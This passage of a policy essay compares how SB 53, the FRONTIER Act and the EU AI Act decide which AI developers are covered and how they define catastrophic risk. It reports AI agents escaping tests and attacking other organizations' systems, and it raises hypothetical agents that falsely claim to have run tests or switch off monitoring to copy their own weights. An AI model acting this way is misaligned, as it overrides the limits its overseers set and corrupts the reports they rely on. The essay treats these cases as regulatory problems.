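Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper has a simpler sample trigger, which covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. It has no revenue test or compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer it only as an illustration, and say that legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute. The dollar figure matches the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act, but under the bill it can be reached over three years, an average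 of about $333 million a year.

### Four invented developers

The differences are easiest to see with examples. The table applies each test to four imaginary companies.

| | Giant laboratory | Rich start-up | Retailer | Large firm below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, last calendar year | $20 billion | None | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $35 billion | None | $115 billion | $25 billion |
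| AI spending, last calendar year | $15 billion | $2 billion | $150 million | $5 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $30 billion | $3 billion | $200 million | $12 billion |
| Operations in largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with basic duties only | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | In neither tier | In neither tier | In neither tier |
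| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The retailer's costs are plausible. If Nvidia H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

SB 53 puts the retailer in its upper tier and the start-up in its lower one, even though the start-up has trained the larger model and spent 15 times as much on AI. *More on SB 53* (2025), a newsletter post from shortly before the bill passed, objects that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post holds that the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, but the inconsistency should bother the law's supporters too. Someone could steal the start-up's model, or the start-up could lose control of it, before the company had any customers.

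The FRONTIER Act also misses the start-up, because of its $50 million revenue test. That test is presumably meant to protect small companies, which the spending test already exempts, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years is not small. The revenue test mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that have chosen not to sell anything yet, which might be doing some of the most ambitious work in the field. Removing it from the lower tier would solve the problem.

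The large firm below the compute threshold is the sort of company Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to cover. It meets both of the FRONTIER Act's financial tests for the upper tier but is exempt because it has never trained a frontier model as the bill defines one. SB 53 exempts it for the same reason. When a law covers only companies that meet every test, a company can avoid it by failing whichever test is easiest to fail, which after Kaplan's disclosure may well be the compute test.

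The sample trigger gives the most sensible results for the first, second and fourth companies, but it leaves out the retailer, which would be a mistake if the retailer's model were dangerous. The paper's answer would probably be that a model costing $150 million is unlikely to be at the frontier, and that a regulator with few experts should focus elsewhere. This answer gets weaker as training gets cheaper. The trigger would also cover a company that spent $1 billion on general-purpose models and produced only bad ones, although a regulator could inspect that company lightly.

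A legislature could cover all four companies by applying the law to any developer that passes either the compute test or the spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such "either-or" tests for two measures of spending. This approach would also cover some harmless companies, so it would make sense to start with light duties for developers that pass only one test.

### Company-wide revenue or AI spending

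SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including a retailer's sales of shoes and groceries. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with more than $500 million in sales in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers. Any of them would enter the law's upper tier by training one frontier model. The post argues that this discourages them from building their own models.

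The practical effect is probably small, as the post acknowledges, because most large companies will license a frontier model and adapt it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a bank that fine-tunes someone else's model would normally stay outside the law. A reader of the post questioned this because the law also counts the original training run. The more natural reading is that a developer counts only its own training runs, not those of the company that supplied its model, but the text could be clearer.

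Counting only revenue from AI would exempt the retailer, but that revenue would be harder to measure. A search company might use a frontier model to improve its results and earn all its money from advertising. Neither the company nor a regulator could say precisely how much of that money came from AI. A company could also give its AI products away with other services and report almost no AI revenue.

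Spending is a better measure because it reflects how much effort a company puts into building AI. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company records it as an immediate expense or an investment. This prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by spreading the cost of a data center over many years. But many data centers both train models and run them for customers, so the company would have to decide how much of the cost to assign to each. The definition also includes spending on security and testing, which gives a developer just below the threshold a slight incentive to cut its safety budget. Excluding that spending would remove the incentive and have little downside.

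The FRONTIER Act's definition covers every kind of AI. If the retailer also spent $1 billion on systems for predicting sales, it would count as a large frontier developer, even though that work had nothing to do with its frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this by counting only work on models meant to perform a wide range of tasks at or above the level of "typical human cognition". But a company could dispute what its research was meant to achieve. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds for needing many technical definitions, but a spending threshold also needs several.

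### Staying below the line

Economists worry that firms will stop growing just short of a threshold, an effect known as bunching. *More on SB 53* cites France's fifty-employee threshold as an example. Brookings describes a concern that AI companies might arrange their operations to stay under SB 53's $500 million threshold.

Deliberately staying below a revenue threshold would rarely be worth it. Suppose a developer has $480 million in revenue and expects 50% growth, to $720 million. Staying at $500 million would mean giving up $220 million in sales. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the company would lose $22 million in a year, which is probably more than it costs to write and follow a safety framework. Bunching just below the threshold is more likely where a company can lower its reported revenue without selling less. For example, a developer that sells through a cloud company might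 record either the full price or only its own share. Bunching is also more likely at a threshold that brings expensive duties, such as the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act.

The period a law measures also matters. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns its first $2 billion in one year stays in the lower tier until the next. The FRONTIER Act's monthly check would identify the company sooner. The Act's three-year window also makes it harder to leave a tier by delaying sales or purchases for a few months. Ball and Ramakrishnan account for sudden growth by including planned spending, which would help cover a start-up that has just raised several billion dollars. But a regulator would need to see the company's budget to enforce this.

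A company might also divide its spending among several legal entities to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this before. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners, linked businesses can count as one employer under labor law, and banking law has tests for whether the same people control several firms. They add that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

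SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address the problem by counting the money of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. However, the federal bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might not include a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. The omission is almost certainly a drafting mistake, since lawyers usually write "directly or through an intermediary", and Congress could fix it by adding the missing words.

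Affiliate rules do not cover companies that work together without common control. A large firm could pay an independent start-up to train a model and then license the result. *More on SB 53* warns that thresholds can favor large buyers who outsource in this way. The start-up's spending would count under the FRONTIER Act, but if a cloud company gave it computing time in return for shares, a lawyer might argue that the start-up had not "paid or incurred" the cost. A legislature could close this gap by counting the market value of any compute a developer receives.

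### Thresholds that can only rise

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was justified. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

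This one-way rule is defensible because inflation and cheaper hardware gradually bring more companies over a fixed threshold, and the official could correct for both without waiting for Congress. The rule also prevents an agency from extending its own power to companies that Congress chose to leave out. California considered a similar limit when it planned to let the Attorney General update SB 53's definitions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, if smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only have proposed a solution to the legislature.

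However, the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary a goal that may require lowering the thresholds. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds. An Under Secretary who read Kaplan's figures in December 2026 might well conclude that 10^26 operations was too high, but could not lower it. Congress could allow decreases as well as increases, and limit the risk of overreach by requiring its own approval for any large decrease.

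## Covering only the largest developers or all general-purpose models

Compute, revenue and spending thresholds are all meant to exempt most developers from frontier AI laws. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. The EU's AI Act instead has at least a few rules for every general-purpose model on the European market. Which approach is better depends largely on how long dangerous abilities remain limited to the companies that develop them first.

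### The case for regulating a few companies

New dangers usually appear first at the companies with the most capable models. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that closed models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls, have always led on tests of hacking skill. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

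The known cases of AI agents breaking out of tests and into other organizations' computers also come from large companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A start-up could have had a similar accident without noticing it or telling anyone, so the public record probably overstates the large companies' share. Still, all three companies have more than enough revenue to fall in the upper tier of the American state laws.

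Regulators also have few experts. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the EU unit that enforces the AI Act against the most advanced labs has 36 people. If they divided their time equally, eight companies would get four or five people each, while with 200 companies each person would have five or six to watch.

Fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that writing a safety framework, testing models and hiring an auditor cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 10% for one with revenue of $20 million. The smaller company might stop building its own models and license one from a larger competitor. This is a good argument for giving small companies lighter duties, but a weaker one for exempting them completely, because some duties cost very little. For example, a duty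 to report serious incidents costs almost nothing in a year when none occur.

A narrow law may also be easier to pass, although the American record supports this only in part. California raised SB 53's revenue threshold partly to satisfy opponents, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it was too narrow. The EU passed a law that covers general-purpose models from companies of every size.

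### The case against exempting smaller developers

An exempt company may take more risk than a covered one. A company worth $50 billion has a lot to lose if its model helps someone attack a hospital network. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can lose at most that amount, and may need an impressive release to raise more money. If the law does not require the start-up to test its model, skipping the tests could be a sensible business decision.

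The evidence for this is only indirect. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. AISI also had little trouble getting past safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but it complied after being asked again a few times.

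Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A user who has the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse, so the developers may have seen little point in strong safeguards. The results are therefore better evidence about open weights than about small companies.

Companies that build products on other people's models can also cause harm. A company might connect a licensed frontier model to a water utility's control system and let it change settings without human approval. The model's developer may have tested it carefully and never heard of the utility. The state laws put no duties on the company that built the product. They also give that company no right to information about the model beyond what the developer must publish, although the company may need more to use the model safely.

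The most common objection to covering only the largest developers is that dangerous abilities spread quickly to cheaper and open-weight models, a claim that can be tested.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index designed to keep the same scale over time. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, at 368.

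The lag changes from week to week. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was another 29 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. Earlier open-weight models do not show a clear trend. On release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the largest companies' real lead could be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

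The lag in hacking is longer than Raschka's three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Barry's figure is at the short end of that range.

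In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. The simulation looks more like a real attack, but AISI gave it less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

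Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long attempt at one of the simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. That task length has doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does not suggest that the gap is closing. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI likens the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

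The longest of these estimates is a year, the top of Amodei's range. The claim that dangerous abilities spread within months is basically right, at least for hacking, though that can mean four months or twelve.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A law that covers only the leading companies may seem pointless if anyone can download a similar model within half a year. Uren (2026) took roughly this view of the argument over Anthropic's Mythos model in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

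The main reply to the objection is that the lead gives people time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A software company could use such a model to search its own code for weaknesses and fix them. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives six months later, many of the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit will already have been fixed.

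This works only if defenders get access early. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share it. A delay like that uses up much of a four-to-seven-month lead.

The fixes also have to reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet gone out in an update. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the weakness, so it can make users less safe until they install it. A hospital that updates its computers once a year will get little benefit from a six-month lead.

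The preparation argument is fairly good for cyberattacks but much weaker for biological weapons. SaferAI's evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. A company can fix a software bug in days, but developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine takes much longer than six months.

The state laws make only partial use of the largest developers' lead over open-weight models. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, which can warn everyone else about what open-weight models may soon be able to do. But the laws don't require developers to give defenders early access to a model, which would be much more useful than a summary.

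Some benefits of a narrow law do not depend on how far ahead the largest developers are. A developer can lose control of an unreleased model, or an employee can steal the model's weights, regardless of what competitors have published. Better security might even lengthen the lead, to the extent that other developers catch up by stealing secrets or training on the leaders' outputs.

### Who builds the models that follow

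The companies close behind the frontier are mostly not small start-ups. One of them is Amazon, which easily passes any revenue test. Yet Ergo may still fall outside the American laws because of their compute threshold. Raschka lists the model as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Using the standard formula, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations:

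10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^14 tokens

That is about twenty times the typical amount for leading models in early 2025. Unless Amazon also did an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, Ergo is probably below the threshold. If so, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for the best American open-weight model, even though one of the world's largest companies made it. Lowering the compute threshold would change this, but removing the exemption for small companies would not.

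The other leading open-weight developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that passed both thresholds would have the same legal duties as OpenAI. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Extending the law to hundreds of small American companies would not help with this, and might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors that ignored the law.

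Congress could instead try to ban open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban might stop American businesses from using the models, but it would do little to stop criminals who had already downloaded them. It would also sacrifice benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and safety researchers can study the weights directly.

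The speed at which abilities spread is therefore a reason for a lower compute threshold, faster work on defenses, and agreements with China, but it is a weaker argument against exempting small companies.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers far more models than the American laws do, but it requires little for most of them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties of "providers", the companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties.

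| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
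| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. That compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one and low enough to include GPT-3 from 2020. Exceptions are possible for overly specialized models above the threshold and for sufficiently general models below it. The Stack reported that when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be.

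A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. The Act is therefore clearer than SB 53 about the status of a bank that fine-tunes a licensed model.

The open-source exemption applies if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and lets anyone use, change and share it for free. The reasoning is that such a model is already fairly transparent. But publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from any of the duties for systemic risk. This is sensible, because the risks of a dangerous model are harder to control once its weights are public.

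The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk category. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

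The Commission's power to designate models addresses the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed. If a company trained a leading model with very little compute, the Commission could designate the model without waiting for new legislation. The Commission would first have to find out how capable the model was, which would be easier after release than before.

The Act also has no revenue or spending test for systemic risk, so a start-up with a frontier model and no revenue would have the full set of duties. This avoids the worst inconsistencies of the American thresholds but makes no allowance for what the start-up can afford.

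The threshold may soon catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. If capable models now need less compute, raising the threshold would exempt some that deserve attention. The Commission could keep the current threshold and accept arguments from more companies that their models are not dangerous, but its small staff would have to assess each argument.

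Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The EU's law is therefore narrower on catastrophic risk than it first appears. A small developer has no duty under these rules to test a model for dangerous abilities if the model falls below 10^25 operations and the Commission has not designated it. The law's wider coverage mainly helps companies that build products with these models, because developers must tell them what a model is for, what it can and cannot do, and how to integrate it. In the EU, a company connecting a model to a water system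 would have a legal right to that information unless it had chosen a qualifying open-source model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines for the first year. Its AI Office began enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, advised by a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Models already on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced tools for whistleblowers and for companies that want to complain about a model they have built on.

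The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company can also face a fine just for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how companies must provide access to their models and how the Commission can appoint outside experts.

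These powers extend to foreign companies, and offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. A Chinese developer of an advanced open-weight model therefore has the same duties as an American developer of a closed one. But as AISI points out, a developer that has published its weights can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. A recall order might persuade European businesses to stop using the model, but it would not delete the copies people already have.

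The Commission has started with formal requests for information. By September it had sent them to more than 30 providers, according to a report that Soares cites. The requests covered security, independent testing and how providers monitor the use of their models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called information requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

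### Whether the Act covers research and testing

The first serious enforcement dispute concerns models that their developers were still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

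The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing something on the market. On this view, a model nobody outside the company can use is not yet a product. Gori thinks there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model.

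The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The rules give this view some support. Providers have to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for customers.

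The two readings differ less than they seem to. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, so both are providers under the Act regardless of the status of the models they were testing. The Commission could argue that they failed to manage a foreseeable risk to outsiders, without claiming any power over ordinary laboratory research. The exemption fits an experiment that stays inside the laboratory much better than one that breaks into another company's computers. But this argument is untested, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ultimately decides what the Act means.

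Winning the argument would not by itself prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond to an order by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the problem. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

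As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report from two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

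## Limiting the law to catastrophic harm

The European investigations concern AI models that broke into other organizations' computers. SB 53 would not normally require a developer to report such a break-in unless it caused death or bodily injury. The American laws address few kinds of harm and cover few companies, and most of their duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, define the term in similar words, but some of the differences are very important.

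### The parts of the definition

The definitions of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act both cover risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A developer has to manage these risks before any harm occurs. Because the definitions include storage, a model can pose a catastrophic risk while its weights sit on a poorly protected server, even if nobody outside the company has used it. Neither text gives a probability at which a risk becomes material.

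Both texts set the same threshold for possible harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would be large enough. This threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since a bad train crash can hurt as many people.

The harm must also come from a single incident, a term neither text defines. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent and released it in three cities on the same day, most people would call that one incident. The count is less clear when copies of one AI agent defraud 200 companies over six months. A developer would benefit from counting 200 incidents, since no single fraud would come near a billion dollars.

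The incident must also involve one of three things: help with a weapon, an attack or crime by the model itself, or the model's escape from human control. On weapons, SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance", while the FRONTIER Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". The FRONTIER Act's wording may be worse, because any help from a chatbot open to everyone is in a sense publicly available. The drafters presumably meant help that people cannot find elsewhere.

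The FRONTIER Act also adds cyber weapons to SB 53's list of weapons, which is probably the most important difference between the two definitions. Under both, a cyberattack by the model itself counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in a power company's network and write the malicious code, and its members approve every step. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not cover this attack, even if it blacks out half the state, because people were overseeing the model. The FRONTIER Act could cover it as help with a cyber weapon, although the bill does not define that term. SB 53's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern, so the gap in California's law may be unintentional.

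A model's escape from control is not enough by itself, since the casualty or damage figures still apply.

### What the definition excludes

Both texts exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A model that recites a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger the textbook already poses. Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same answer. However, if a free open-weight model already provides the information, a developer that withholds it may not prevent much harm.

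The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer would not have to treat a lawful military strike planned with its model as a catastrophic risk. This exclusion does not extend to state or foreign governments. Another exclusion covers harm caused by a model together with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds almost nothing, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

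The texts differ on financial losses. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and a share in a company is arguably intangible property. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a company's data and the company's stock market value fell by $3 billion, a lawyer could argue that the total exceeded California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act excludes "the loss of value of equity", which is reasonable because share prices fall for many reasons and often recover. But neither text mentions lost sales. A port that closed for a month after a cyberattack might lose a billion dollars of business without any damage to property in the ordinary sense.

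### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident," which determines when a developer must report. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most capable model, the developer could wait until somebody got hurt before telling the state, and by then the state might be able to do little.

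The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both kinds of incident. This is a clear improvement, because a theft or escape that harms nobody may be the best warning a regulator gets. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be reportable under the bill, if a court agreed that a model attacking another company during a test amounts to "loss of control", which neither text defines.

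The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also dropped the injury requirement, but it left out SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers and did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident. The July bill restored both provisions.

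### Four hard examples

The table applies the two definitions to four invented cases. In each, assume that the model is above the compute threshold.

| Example | Catastrophic risk? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot linked to 60 separate suicides | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| An AI agent's cyberattack that costs $900 million | This attack is too small, but the danger of a larger one may qualify | Only if there was also an injury or deception of the developer | Yes, if the developer lost control of the model |
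| A model that deceives its developer but harms nobody | Only if it could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe | Yes, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition |
| Biased decisions affecting millions of people | No | No | No |

The chatbot case does not meet two parts of the definition. The deaths happened separately, and encouraging someone to end their life fits none of the routes, since it would not normally be murder or assault if a person did it. Removing the single-incident requirement, as the June draft did, would not have been enough to cover it. Every chatbot sometimes gives answers that its developer tried to prevent, so it would be a stretch for a family's lawyer to argue that the developer had lost control of this one because it broke the developer's rules.

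After the $900 million attack, an attack costing over a billion dollars is plainly foreseeable, so the developer's safety framework has to address that danger. But the developer may not have to report the $900 million attack to the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report depends on whether the agent attacked on its own initiative, which would count as being out of control, or followed a criminal's instructions, which would not. The reporting deadlines are also a practical problem, because it may not be clear within 72 hours, or even 15 days, whether an attack will end up costing $900 million or $1.1 billion.

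Deception is the only case where both texts require a report even if there is no harm. Whether a report is required depends largely on whether the developer judges that the deception shows a higher catastrophic risk. A coding agent that falsely says it ran tests probably does not qualify, but an agent that switches off its monitoring to copy its own weights should. Both texts exempt deception in tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible because companies might otherwise run fewer of these tests. The exemption does not apply if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer in a test of something else, such as mathematics.

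If a bank used a frontier model to screen loan applications and the model rejected qualified applicants because of their race, the harm would not count as catastrophic, however many people it affected. Nobody would be physically injured or lose property they already had, and discrimination is not one of the listed routes.

### Why catastrophic harm might need its own law

A bank that has discriminated against loan applicants can reconsider their applications and pay compensation, which repairs some of the damage. Nothing comparable is possible after a pandemic. The developer could not pay for the damage either, since a company worth $50 billion cannot cover losses of $500 billion. The law therefore has to act before harms on this scale occur.

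The victims of a catastrophe also have little chance to protect themselves. People who die in a biological attack may never have used an AI model, and they cannot avoid the danger by choosing a safer product. But this argument applies to smaller harms too. A 13-year-old in a long conversation with a chatbot cannot easily judge the model's safety, and neither can a loan applicant who does not know that a model made the decision.

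Many ordinary harms are also already illegal. A lender may not discriminate by race, with or without AI. States have been adding narrower rules. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that Nevada bans schools from using AI to do the work of counselors or psychologists, and that Illinois and Utah have passed similar restrictions. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky require a self-driving car to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if its system fails. Arkansas also requires it to be able to handle railroad crossings, a detail that a general law on frontier developers would not mention. Legislators can write better rules for an ordinary harm once they know where it occurs, and SB 53 does not prevent them from doing so.

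This is a good reason to leave biased lending out of a frontier AI law. It is a weaker reason to leave out chatbots, because the company that trained the model often runs the chatbot too, and there may be no bank or school between the company and the user for an older law to regulate.

### The harms that people can already see

Tran describes some skeptics who think a focus on existential threats distracts from immediate problems such as bias, fraud and disinformation. In June 2026, more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other signatories made a related complaint to Congress in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They wrote that chatbots had held sexualized conversations with children and pushed minors toward suicide. They also cited a finding that about 15% of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake (a fake image or video made with AI) of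 someone at their school.

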